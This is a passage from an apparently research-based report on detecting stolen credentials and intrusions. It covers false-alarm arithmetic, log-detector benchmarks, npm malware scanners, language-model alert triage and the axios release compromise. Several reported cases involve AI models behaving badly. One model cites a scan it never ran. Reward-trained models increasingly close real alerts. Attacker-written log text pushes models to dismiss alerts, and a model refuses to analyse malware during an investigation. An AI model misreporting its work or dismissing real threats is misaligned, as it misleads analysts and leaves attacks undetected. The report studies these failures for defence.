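He compared published detectors with this standard and found that the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The evidence for this was thin because the anomaly results came from a single earlier report. He also conceded that his assumptions fit stolen identities less well, because an intruder using one may leave traces in many more records. If the intruder on the invented platform set off 300 alerts instead of three, precision would rise to only about 3%, but analysts would have 300 chances to notice.

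Bayes' rule also implies that an hour with no alert on the invented platform is harmless with a probability of more than 99.999999%. This would be equally true if the detector were switched off, so months without an alert are poor evidence that it works.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue more broadly that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. One difference is how much harm errors do. A shop's recommendation system can be wrong most of the time and still sell things, but a detector that flagged 1% of harmless credential-hours would raise 500 false alerts an hour on the invented platform.

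### When signals share a cause

In the example, precision rose to a quarter because call bursts and new addresses were independent in harmless activity. In practice, one harmless event often causes both. When an engineer moves a build service to new machines, its credential appears at new addresses while dozens of programs restart and make identity calls. Precision therefore depends on how often a harmless burst also comes from a new address.

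| Chance that a harmless burst also comes from a new address | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 9 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 88 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 876 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,380 | 0.07% |

Even slight dependence between the signals removes most of the benefit. If one harmless burst in 100 comes from a move to new machines, and the signals are otherwise independent, about 96 false alerts remain and precision is 3%. Requiring both signals can also make the detector miss an intruder. A thief who uses the token from the owner's own laptop doesn't trigger the address check, so the detector raises no alert.

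Many systems use a softer form of correlation, in which each signal adds to a running risk for the account. In one of Canale's versions, a signal with weight w changes the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two signals of weight 0.5 produce a risk of 0.75, enough to pass the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours. Canale also reduces a signal's weight if the rule behind it fires often, which he calls rarity weighting. A rule that fires 90 times a day counts for a tenth of its nominal weight. Rarity weighting made a large difference in the simulation. "Tuned" in the table means that the rules included exceptions for known harmless activity, as a security team would add over time.

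| Method in Canale's simulation | False alerts a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, one event at a time | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Baselines for new behaviour and unusual volumes | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Event sequences | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined with rarity weighting | 11 | 63% | 63% |
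| The same, with risk spreading between linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The fixed patterns found the most attacks, but they also raised 4,640 false alerts a day, too many for anyone to have had time to notice the attacks. The last method passes part of each signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, so a strange login on a laptop also raises the estimated risk of its owner's production account. This helped most with attacks that left traces in several layers of telemetry. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the method found 81% of these attacks, compared with 62% without the links. The links have to be accurate, though. When Canale removed the list of device owners, a combined detector raised 64% more false alerts.

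Rarity weighting can also make the detector miss attacks. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, "new program" became a common signal and lost nearly all its weight. The detector then found 5% of the attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. The same would presumably happen on Spaces.

Canale describes the simulation's favourable results as best cases, because every layer was logged and, by default, every identity could be matched. The method in the last row of the table found 97% of attacks of the earlier types, but only 30% of those of types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The base rate was also unrealistic. A company of 200 people would get 11 to 19 false alerts a day, or 4,000 to 7,000 a year. With one real intrusion a year, precision would be nearly as bad as on the invented platform.

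### Why benchmark scores look so much better

Published tests of log detectors often report nearly perfect scores, partly because test data contain far more anomalies than real logs contain intrusions, and partly because the test data closely resemble the training data.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, studied both effects with six detectors and two widely used sets of logs. HDFS comes from a distributed file system, and 2.9% of its sessions are anomalous. BGL comes from a supercomputer. The researchers split it into windows of 100 lines, and 10.1% of the windows are anomalous. They scored detectors by average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal activity. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of anomalies in the data.

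Researchers usually split such data into training and test sets at random. On HDFS, a random split left 99.95% of test sessions with exactly the same event counts as some training session, so a detector could score well by memorizing the training sessions. XGBoost, a common method, scored 0.999 using event counts. When Xiao and colleagues put all sessions with identical counts in the same set, its average fell to 0.692. On BGL, they trained the detectors on the earliest 70% of the log and tested them on the rest, as a real team would have to. XGBoost's score fell from 0.998 to 0.448, and the best of the six detectors reached only 0.676. Almost half of the message types in the BGL log first appeared in the test period.

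The ranking of the detectors also changed. Logistic regression, the simplest model tested, came near the bottom on randomly split HDFS data but first when the repeated patterns were separated. Results also varied with the period, and XGBoost on event counts reached 0.902 in one earlier stretch of BGL. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a single score on a single split.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how many anomalies a reviewer with limited time would find. They trained a detector on logs from one of two systems, BGL and HDFS, and applied it to logs from the other, giving it the second system's message types but no labels. A reviewer who read the top-ranked 1% of windows would have found 4.4% of the anomalies in BGL and 6.8% of those in HDFS. One who read the top 5% would have found 15.7% and 22.1%. The 1% figure for BGL is less poor than it looks, because 1% of the windows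 could hold at most about a tenth of the anomalies.

A more basic evaluation mistake is to test a detector on its own training data. *TriCalRAG* (2026) initially did this with DeepLog, a well-known detector that learns to predict the next event in a log, and obtained an F1 score of 0.913. The normal sequences in that test came from DeepLog's training data, so the paper replaced the test with one on unseen sequences. Half of the cases in the corrected test were still anomalies, a far higher share than a security team sees in practice.

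Random splits may inflate scores less for detectors that learn without labels. Nyyssölä and colleagues ran 672 combinations of simple unsupervised detectors, data formats and preparation steps on seven sets of logs. Shuffling the data did not inflate these detectors' scores, though it did inflate those of supervised detectors in the same set-up. Xiao and colleagues' six detectors all learned from labelled examples, so their largest drops may not apply to an unsupervised baseline. But results varied so much between datasets that Nyyssölä and colleagues could not recommend any method for general use. Converting messages to standard templates, a routine first step, helped on some logs and hurt on others.

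Most of these logs record technical failures on supercomputers and data-processing systems. To find out how a detector will perform, a hub's operators have to test it on the hub's own logs, in time order, and count the false alerts per day.

### The same arithmetic for npm scanners

Tools that scan packages for malware have the same base-rate problem, though they read files instead of events. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows four of the tools. The false alarm counts for GuardDog and SAP follow from the published precision and recall (the share of malware found). The last column applies Bayes' rule, assuming that 1 upload in 1,000 is malicious.

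| Tool | Malware found | Harmless packages flagged, of 7,288 | Precision in the benchmark | Precision at 1 malicious upload in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static version), flags sensitive functions | 98.7% | 6,234 | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| GuardDog, traces data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 179 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| IntelGuard, gives a language model similar known malware to compare | 93.8% | 108 | 98.2% | 6% |
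| SAP (decision tree), learns from statistics about the files | 65.6% | 5 | 99.9% | About 49% |

IntelGuard has the best F1 score in the benchmark, where 47% of packages are malicious. At a realistic base rate, the SAP decision tree would have much better precision, although it misses a third of the malware. This precision estimate is very rough because it is based on only five false alarms. All four tools may be more precise on ordinary uploads, because popular packages trigger more false alarms than randomly chosen ones.

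Guo and colleagues trace most errors to malicious and harmless packages calling the same functions, an ambiguity that anomaly detectors also face. A program that runs a system command may be building software or opening a back door. Of the malicious packages, 72% abused installation scripts, which many legitimate build tools use in the same way.

Their results also give evidence that signals are dependent, even between tools that work as differently as GuardDog and IntelGuard. If the two tools' false alarms were independent, both would flag only about three of the 7,288 harmless packages. The published precision for packages flagged by both implies that the actual number was about 29. In the assumed registry, requiring both tools to agree would still help, but it would give a precision of about 18%, rather than the 70% expected if their errors were independent.

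Accepting a flag from either tool can also add many false alarms. Adding Packj to GuardDog this way caught 665 more malicious packages but raised 6,015 more false alarms, and precision fell from 97% to 50%.

Detectors trained on old malware also missed more of the newer malware. The SAP decision tree found 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to malware becoming simpler, and so more like ordinary code. This is a problem for anomaly detection, which works only if hostile activity looks different from ordinary activity.

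One tool in the comparison, EMPHunter, is an anomaly detector in the strict sense. It groups the installation scripts of new packages and ranks the outliers, without needing examples of malware. Given one malicious package among 111 harmless ones, it ranked the malicious one first in 49% of trials and among the top ten in 80%. It can only rank packages that have an installation script, which excluded 18% of the malware. Someone would also have to read ten scripts for every 112 packages, which might be feasible for a company's private repository but hardly for npm.

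The benchmark labels packages by their behaviour and evasion techniques, and doesn't separate hijacked projects from packages uploaded by impostors. It therefore can't show whether scanners do better or worse when an attacker adds a few lines to a package people already trust.

### Severity, queues and paging

An alert's severity depends on more than its anomaly score. A strange login to a test account may score higher than a slightly odd use of a token that can publish a popular model, but the team should investigate the token first. A typical severity rule combines the score with what the credential can do and how many signals agree. For example, a team might page someone at night if the risk is at least 0.9 and the credential can publish files or read production secrets, queue alerts between 0.7 and 0.9 for working hours, and only store the rest.

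These thresholds affect whether anyone looks at an alert in time. On the invented platform, the call count alone raises a false alert every hour, which is too often to page someone, so the team would have to leave these alerts, including any true ones, in the queue. Alerts that need both signals arrive about once a month if the signals are independent, which is rare enough to page someone even at night. Better precision therefore lets the team respond faster and reduces its work. Hugging Face's repairs after the July 2026 intrusion included its paging as well as its detection.

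There is little direct evidence on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. He also expected staff to learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were true, even when the total was small enough to investigate.

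The order of the queue matters when a team can read only part of it. A case file holds one day's alerts about one account or machine. Canale estimated that analysts who opened the ten top-ranked case files each day would find 46% of attacks with the method that spread risk along links, 25% with tuned rules and 21% with rarity weighting alone. Spreading risk along links also created several case files for the same attack, and the duplicates took up places in the queue. Merging them would help, and some companies now also have a language model do the first reading.

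The number of false alerts is hard to fix in advance. Canale chose thresholds on three simulated worlds to allow ten false alerts a day, then applied them to seven others. The average stayed close to ten, but each of the better methods exceeded ten in two to four of the seven worlds. A fast-growing platform also has to improve its ranking to keep finding the same share of attacks within the same number of false alerts. With ten times as many people and events, one of the stronger methods found 32% of attacks within ten false alerts a day, down from 62%, because each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity.

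People who run websites have long faced the same problem with outages. In Help Net Security's *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026), Mattias Geniar, chief technology officer of the monitoring company Oh Dear, recommends alerting on changes from a baseline instead of absolute numbers. At a previous company, his team met every Monday to review the past week's alerts and asked whether each one was useful and had the right severity. A weekly review should suit security teams too, because it gradually removes rules whose alerts nobody acts on.

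Geniar also advises alerting only when an anomaly lasts for a set time, since an error rate that jumps for 30 seconds and recovers is rarely worth waking someone for. This works poorly for detecting stolen credentials, because a thief can clone a small repository within 30 seconds, and a return to normal may only mean that the thief has finished.

Waiting to respond to an alert has some value, because more evidence may arrive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that acting on every signal wastes resources when most are false, but ignoring signals makes a detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. The right wait surely depends on what the credential can do. A team might wait until morning to investigate an odd login to a read-only account, but an attacker with a token that can replace a widely used model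 could harm thousands of users in that time.

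## How well do language models triage security alerts?

Language models can close most of the false alerts they receive, but in tests they have also closed many alerts about real attacks. How many attacks they miss depends at least as much on what evidence they see and which alerts they are allowed to close as on which model is used.

### How triage works

A language model is too slow and expensive to read every event, so it usually runs after the detectors and correlation. In Canale's simulation, the model received one alert at a time, with the account or machine concerned, its risk score and the rule behind the alert. It also received up to 25 of the underlying events and some context, which for a person included their role, usual working hours and whether they were on call. The model returned a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of the events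 it relied on and a short summary. In the simplest version, a benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

An agent, which is a model that can use software tools over several steps, can also look for more evidence. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) could search in four ways: fetching alerts by rule, machine and period; looking up an address or user name; counting alerts; and looking for spikes and rare combinations. On a hub, an agent with an alert about a publishing token might search for the token's other uploads, then for other accounts at the same address.

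Correlation and the risk score do most of the grouping and ranking before the model sees an alert. An agent can find further related events, but its verdict mainly determines whether an analyst looks at the alert. The analyst then decides how to respond, such as by revoking a token. An analyst may never see a closed alert, so wrongly closing one is usually worse than passing on a harmless one.

### A simulated company with 26 kinds of attack

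Canale's November 2026 study follows attacks from the raw events to the analysts' queue. He simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Its 200 employees use 343 devices and 16 internal applications, and its 23 services run on 166 machines. The 35 log sources share identifiers, so a detector can follow a person from a laptop to a production server. The simulator injects 26 types of anomaly from five scenarios and labels every event that belongs to an attack.

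| Scenario | Types of anomaly | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised laptop reaches internal applications | 5 | An unknown device; one account in two distant cities within minutes |
| An unverified program runs in production | 3 | A build from unreviewed source code; a change submitted without review |
| An insider abuses privileged access | 3 | Emergency access with no emergency; approval within seconds of a request |
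| Someone copies out model weights or user data | 6 | A personal job loads the production model; a service reads far more than usual |
| An intruder misuses a legitimate service | 9 | A service calls a function it has never called; a container opens credential files |

The simulator also labels harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage.

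Canale compared eleven families of pipeline. Seven turn events into signals, two combine signals into alerts, and two pass alerts to a language model. The detectors processed between 44,000 and 1.07 million events a second on one processor core, depending on the method, and cost less than $0.0003 per million events. Detection depended heavily on events from production machines and their network connections. Without them, one combined method found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Removing performance data, which made up 14% of all events, made no measurable difference.

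When staff installed 300 harmless programs a day, rarity weighting had hidden most new malicious ones. Adding scores from a classifier that reads program files raised detection from 5% to 93%. But when the harmless programs came from build tools missing from its training data, the classifier alone produced 57 false alerts a day.

The scored period of the language-model test lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. Correlation had found 39 of them before the models read anything. Canale used two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

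| Who reads the alerts first | Attacks that still reach an analyst | False alerts a day | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 | 32.7 | None |
| Flash-lite | 22 | 2.7 | $0.20 |
| Flash-lite, closing only lower-risk alerts and only at high confidence | 28 | 7.3 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals going straight to analysts | 30 | 2.0 | $1.52 |
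| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 30 | 9.3 | $2.91 |

Gemini 4 alone filtered out 44 false alerts, but also 12 attacks that the detectors had found. At a company with one detected attack a year, the same rates would spare analysts about 10,700 false alerts, with a 31% chance of filtering out the attack. Some teams might accept that risk for alerts about a test server, but surely not for alerts about a token that can be used to replace a popular model.

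Canale's recommended pipeline gives the model less authority. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model may close any other alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 would have reached analysts whatever the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, and it cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

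This result depends heavily on redundancy, because Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events but left another alert open for each of those attacks. An intruder who makes a single strange download may trigger only one alert. Losing none in 25 is also compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%, and the model lost four attacks in three new runs.

Like the detectors, the whole pipeline did worse on new types of attack, finding 88% of attacks of the earlier types but only 17% of attacks of later types. The model discarded none of the attacks that the detectors flagged in those runs, but it couldn't recover attacks that had never produced an alert.

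He also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which a company could run on its own machines without sending its logs elsewhere. After one pass through labelled examples, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. After two passes it missed none, with 10.2 false alerts a day. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, led to more errors on unfamiliar attack types. In six runs, the share of these alerts that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%.

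The reward may explain why. Closing a false alert scored 1 point, and closing a real one lost 1 point. Sending a real alert for review scored 0.5, and sending a false one scored nothing. If an alert is real with probability p, closing it scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Most security teams would want a far lower limit. Canale calls this explanation a hypothesis. He made the penalty for closing a real alert five times larger, which helped in one run but not in another.

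When the model acted on its own verdicts, the company contained attacks faster but contained fewer of them. With a simulated person reviewing every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. With automatic containment, it contained 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes, and needed six reviews a day. The model also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity.

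### Why models close real alerts

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a working log-search system and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tested five common approaches, ranging from a few quick searches to three separate investigations decided by majority vote. Every approach missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the simplest approach, which was also the cheapest, had the best overall score.

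Many mistakes followed searches that returned nothing. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or period. Asking the model to review its own verdicts introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

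The researchers then built AIDA, which has three roles. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third makes the decision, applying a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. If 1 in 1,000 alerts were real, about 8% of the alerts AIDA escalated would be real, and analysts would still have much less work.

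AIDA's F1 score of 0.958 came from a sample in which attack alerts were easy to identify. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither had fired on anything harmless. Escalating those two types of alert and closing everything else would have scored 0.989 without a language model. Nearly all the attack alerts also concerned scanning, an early step in an attack. AIDA caught one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining greater privileges. A second scenario is better evidence because its attacks were more varied. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts in that scenario and scored 0.927.

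It is also unclear how much the three roles help. In a smaller test, the first role alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952. That difference could be due to chance, and the full system used more than five times as much text. The underlying model clearly matters. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's score in this test, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098.

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in which access to evidence made an even larger difference. Four models received an alert and a summary of network logs, and none identified the attack in any case. When given prepared searches and a fixed series of steps, the same models identified it in 93% of cases on average. GPT-5-mini was right about every malicious case but called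 every harmless case uncertain, so it would have saved analysts no work. The study used one attack scenario and an invented alert.

### Reconstructing an intrusion

Reconstruction begins once a team knows, or strongly suspects, that someone has broken in. Investigators want to know what the intruder did, in what order and with which credentials. They can spend hours on this, and they need far more evidence than they would for triage. In Canale's simulation, the alerts that one combined method raised about an attack contained on average 46% of the attack's events. A model may also refuse to analyse malicious material, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July 2026.

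*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models investigate security alerts. It uses records from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud, stored in 57 tables. A typical question gives the model one alert and some related details, and the model must search the tables for a fact connected to another alert, such as an account or address. The best model on the 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.606. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, OpenAI's o3 0.456 and GPT-4.1 0.338. The scores include partial credit for wrong answers that contain intermediate steps, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. The step before the final answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. Every question assumes a real attack, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would leave harmless activity alone.

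Models did much worse without an alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no hints, and asked for the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. The task is stricter than real detection, where one correct flag may be enough to start an investigation, but the result is still a good reason to run conventional detectors first and have the model triage their alerts.

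*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses written questions to test two narrower skills: interpreting records of what malware did in an isolated test environment, and understanding reports on attackers. Cyber Security News reported accuracy of about 15% to 28% on the 609 malware questions and 43% to 53% on the 588 questions about reports. A model could answer such questions well and still run the wrong search during triage.

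All the models tested in these three benchmarks have newer successors, and scores on *ExCyTIn-Bench* rose quickly from one generation to the next. So the low scores are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Trials with analysts and real alerts

Most results from real alert queues come from companies that sell triage software. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports Stellar Cyber's own figures from 124 days of customer trials. The company's software evaluated 138,475 alerts, closed 8,047 as false and escalated 1,875 as real threats. The closed alerts made up 64% of its verdicts, which implies that it reached verdicts on about 12,600 alerts, or 9% of those it evaluated.

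Stellar Cyber also reported that analysts and the software agreed 99.7% of the time. If this applies to all the verdicts, they disagreed on about 38. A buyer would want to know how many of those were real attacks whose alerts the software had closed. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove accuracy, because analysts and software can miss the same attack. The company keeps a human review step.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a test of Microsoft's own product, reports a 550% gain in efficiency at finding malicious emails among those that users had reported. Analysts checked the emails that the agent considered malicious as carefully as before. They checked the others less carefully, and agreed with the agent much more often than analysts working without it did. The paper concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless has little benefit.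 The same behavior means that a person who approves a model's decisions to close alerts may catch few of its mistakes. A team could instead have analysts judge a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the model's verdicts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) compared analysts with and without a product from Dropzone AI. Those who used it finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The alerts were simulated, and the study measured people working with a model, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would close alerts alone.

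### Objections to relying on a model

A common complaint is that models give plausible but wrong explanations. In a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS, reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident answers that turned out to be wrong. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation*, which describes a vendor's own test, gives the example of a model that calls a malicious file clean and cites a scan it never ran. Drawing on work on outages at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is extremely good at reading logs but still struggles to tell a cause from something that happened at the same time.

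Software can catch the invented scan by comparing the model's answer with the record of its searches. Elastic's test grades models on which tools they used as well as on their final text. Canale's models had to cite specific events, and they never cited one that was missing from the evidence. But accurate citations don't guarantee a correct verdict. After training, 99% of the events that Qwen3-4B cited in attack alerts belonged to the attack, yet it closed 16% to 27% of those alerts. Stated confidence wasn't much help either. On a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, flash-lite's stated confidence was no better than answering 50% every time.

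Logs also contain text that intruders wrote, such as file names and their stated reasons for requesting access. Canale found that a determined attacker could make a model wrongly close more alerts, and that limiting the model's authority reduced this risk but didn't remove it. Telling the model to treat log text as untrusted is sensible, but a rule that sends high-risk alerts to a person, whatever the model's verdict, is safer because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

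The evidence on consistency is mixed. When Canale repeated one triage run with randomness set to zero, all 169 verdicts stayed the same, but Gemini 4 could still vary at that setting. The choice of approach can matter more than chance. Tsegai and colleagues tested five approaches with the same model and logs. Only 32 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by all five, while 199 were caught by at least one. A majority vote among three runs of one approach still missed 54% of the attack alerts. Escalating every alert that any approach flagged would have caught 88% of them, but would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts.

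Cost is a problem only if the model reads much more than the alerts. AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds per alert. At that price, reading the 85 alerts a day in Canale's simulation would cost about $9, the 4,732 signals behind them about $516, and all 422,500 events about $46,000. Canale's own model calls cost less than a cent each. At this volume, reserving a graphics processor for two days to run a small model locally would have cost about $190, compared with about $2 for Gemini 4.

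### What simulated logs can't show about a live hub

Canale tested the language models only in the simulation, where the logs were unusually complete, but he also ran the detectors on real records from a defence research exercise. One method found all three labelled attacks in those records, with 109 false alerts a day. No method found any of the attacks when limited to ten false alerts a day.

A hub also has much less information about its users than the simulated company had about its staff. When Canale removed the information about roles, working hours and devices, the share of attacks that flash-lite passed on to an analyst fell from 30% to 21%. Hugging Face can collect such details about its employees, but it has no comparable directory of its 13 million users. Without these details, a language model may have trouble telling a student who downloads 200 models for a thesis from a thief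 with a stolen token.

A simulation includes only the harmless activity and attacks that its author thought of. The programs on Spaces are far more varied than the simulated harmless activity, and none of Canale's 26 attack types involves a publishing token or an altered public release. The closest are the unverified builds and the copying of model weights.

A hub could test a model on the hub's own alerts before letting it close any. Staff would still handle every alert, and the team would record the model's verdicts separately for comparison. Months of this might show how much work the model would save, but real intrusions are rare and the test might not include any. To find out whether the model misses attacks, the team would also have to stage intrusions, preferably ones designed by people who did not build the detectors.

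## Can release records reveal a stolen publishing credential?

Package registries publish a record of how each release arrived, and a change in that pattern can reveal a stolen credential to people who can't see the registry's private logs. If a project has always released from the same build service and a new version comes from somebody's personal account, a thief may have uploaded it. The check works only if earlier releases left evidence to compare with, and most hijacked packages have no such evidence. It also can't distinguish a thief from a maintainer who uploads an urgent fix by hand.

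### What a release record shows

Under trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which source repository and build workflow may release a package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed proof of identity, and npm exchanges the proof for a short-lived credential. npm still accepts ordinary tokens for the package unless the maintainer disallows them.

Provenance is a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced a release. npm creates it automatically when trusted publishing releases a public package from a public repository. Maintainers have no permanent signing key to protect, because the public signing service Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log designed to expose tampering. Provenance doesn't prove that the code is harmless, as npm's *Generating provenance statements* notes,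 but it links the package to source code that developers can inspect.

In November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added an automatic check of these records. It ranks releases from a trusted publisher above those with provenance alone, and those with provenance above those with no evidence. If a user turns on the "no-downgrade" policy, pnpm refuses any release that ranks below an earlier release of the same package. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* also describes settings that exempt particular packages, or releases older than a chosen age, from the check.

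Researchers were comparing package updates with earlier ones before npm had provenance records. In *Detecting Suspicious Package Updates* (2019), Garrett, Ferreira and colleagues applied anomaly detection to npm updates, using features of the code that an attacker might exploit. Their method flagged a confirmed malicious update and reduced the number of updates people would have to review, though they didn't consider it a complete solution. pnpm's check uses only information about how a release was published, not its code.

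### The axios compromise

axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over its lead maintainer's account published two malicious releases, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both added a dependency (another package that installs along with axios) containing a program that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

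Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares npm's records of axios 1.14.1 and the last genuine release before it. The final row of the table comes from Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026).

| Record | Genuine release, 1.14.0 | Malicious release, 1.14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub's build service | The maintainer's personal account |
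| Trusted publisher | Present | Absent |
| Maintainer's e-mail address | The usual one | A new one |
| Matching tag in the source repository | Present | Absent |

Anyone could have seen these differences as soon as the release appeared, but the first known alert came from a scan of the malicious code. Socket, a company that scans packages, flagged the new dependency at 00:05 UTC, six minutes after its publication and 16 minutes before axios 1.14.1 came out. That alert could not have shown that axios would soon depend on the package.

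The security company StepSecurity did use the release record. In *Behind the Scenes*, Sharma (2026) describes how the company's automated analysis rejected axios 1.14.1 because of six signs, including the missing provenance and a dependency that the code never used. The company's monitoring software also saw build machines connect to an unfamiliar address after installing the release. The system paged the chief technology officer, who confirmed the compromise within minutes. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the missing provenance alone would have made anyone look.

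According to the maintainer's timeline, quoted by Solar Designer (2026) in a message to a security mailing list, axios 1.14.1 was published at 00:21, the first outside detections came at about 01:00, and both releases were removed at 03:15. Datadog Security Labs put the removal at about 03:40. Meanwhile, the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete public warnings, about 20 times by Sharma's count. Another axios maintainer lacked the permissions to lock out the account and had to contact npm.

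Detection was therefore much faster than removal, but still too slow for some victims. According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. A check at installation doesn't depend on anyone else raising an alarm, and pnpm's policy would have refused both malicious releases.

Reports differ on which credential the attacker used. Sharma says it was a long-lived token, while Datadog Security Labs describes a direct session on the maintainer's account. npm's public records can't settle the question because they don't distinguish token uploads from manual ones.

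### How often the policy blocks harmless releases

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how often pnpm's policy blocks installs and which attacks it would stop. The live test, in September 2026, covered the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and 997 drawn at random from those updated most recently. With the policy on and other settings at their defaults, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install the latest version of 16 popular packages (1.6%) and 76 recently updated ones (7.6%). The failure rate was 9.2% in a second random draw a week later.

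In most cases, pnpm rejected a dependency, not the requested package. All 92 failures came from 34 releases. One of them, version 6.3.1 of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages and 15 of the others. Because so few releases caused the failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate among popular packages is wide, from 0.0% to 4.5%.

The rule also seldom blocks ordinary releases. It would block 83 of 18,225 stable npm releases in Santos-Grueiro's samples, or about 1 in 220, and 66 of those came from a single package that had stopped including provenance. But hijacked releases are surely much rarer than 1 in 220, so most blocks must be false alarms.

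Users deal with the blocks by adding exemptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable the policy, and 37.1% of them exempt at least one release. Most exemptions name an exact version, which is fairly safe if someone has reviewed that version. Exempting a whole package also lets through anything a thief later publishes under its name.

Another installer, aube, has a similar check but by default exempts 12 packages entirely because their records are inconsistent. The list in aube's *Trust policy downgrades* includes semver, eslint-config-prettier, which attackers hijacked in 2025, and ua-parser-js, which they hijacked in 2021. pnpm's rule flags all four malicious eslint-config-prettier releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, but aube's default exemption would have let them past this check.

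### Which attacks it would have caught

Santos-Grueiro rebuilt the records of 41 malicious releases from advisories and post-mortems because registries had removed the releases. They came from 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In each incident, the attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages.

pnpm's rule, with an equivalent for PyPI, flags 17 of the 41. They belong to five incidents, exactly those in which the package had published provenance or similar evidence before the attack. The other 24 releases had nothing to fall short of, and 13 of them came out before npm supported provenance.

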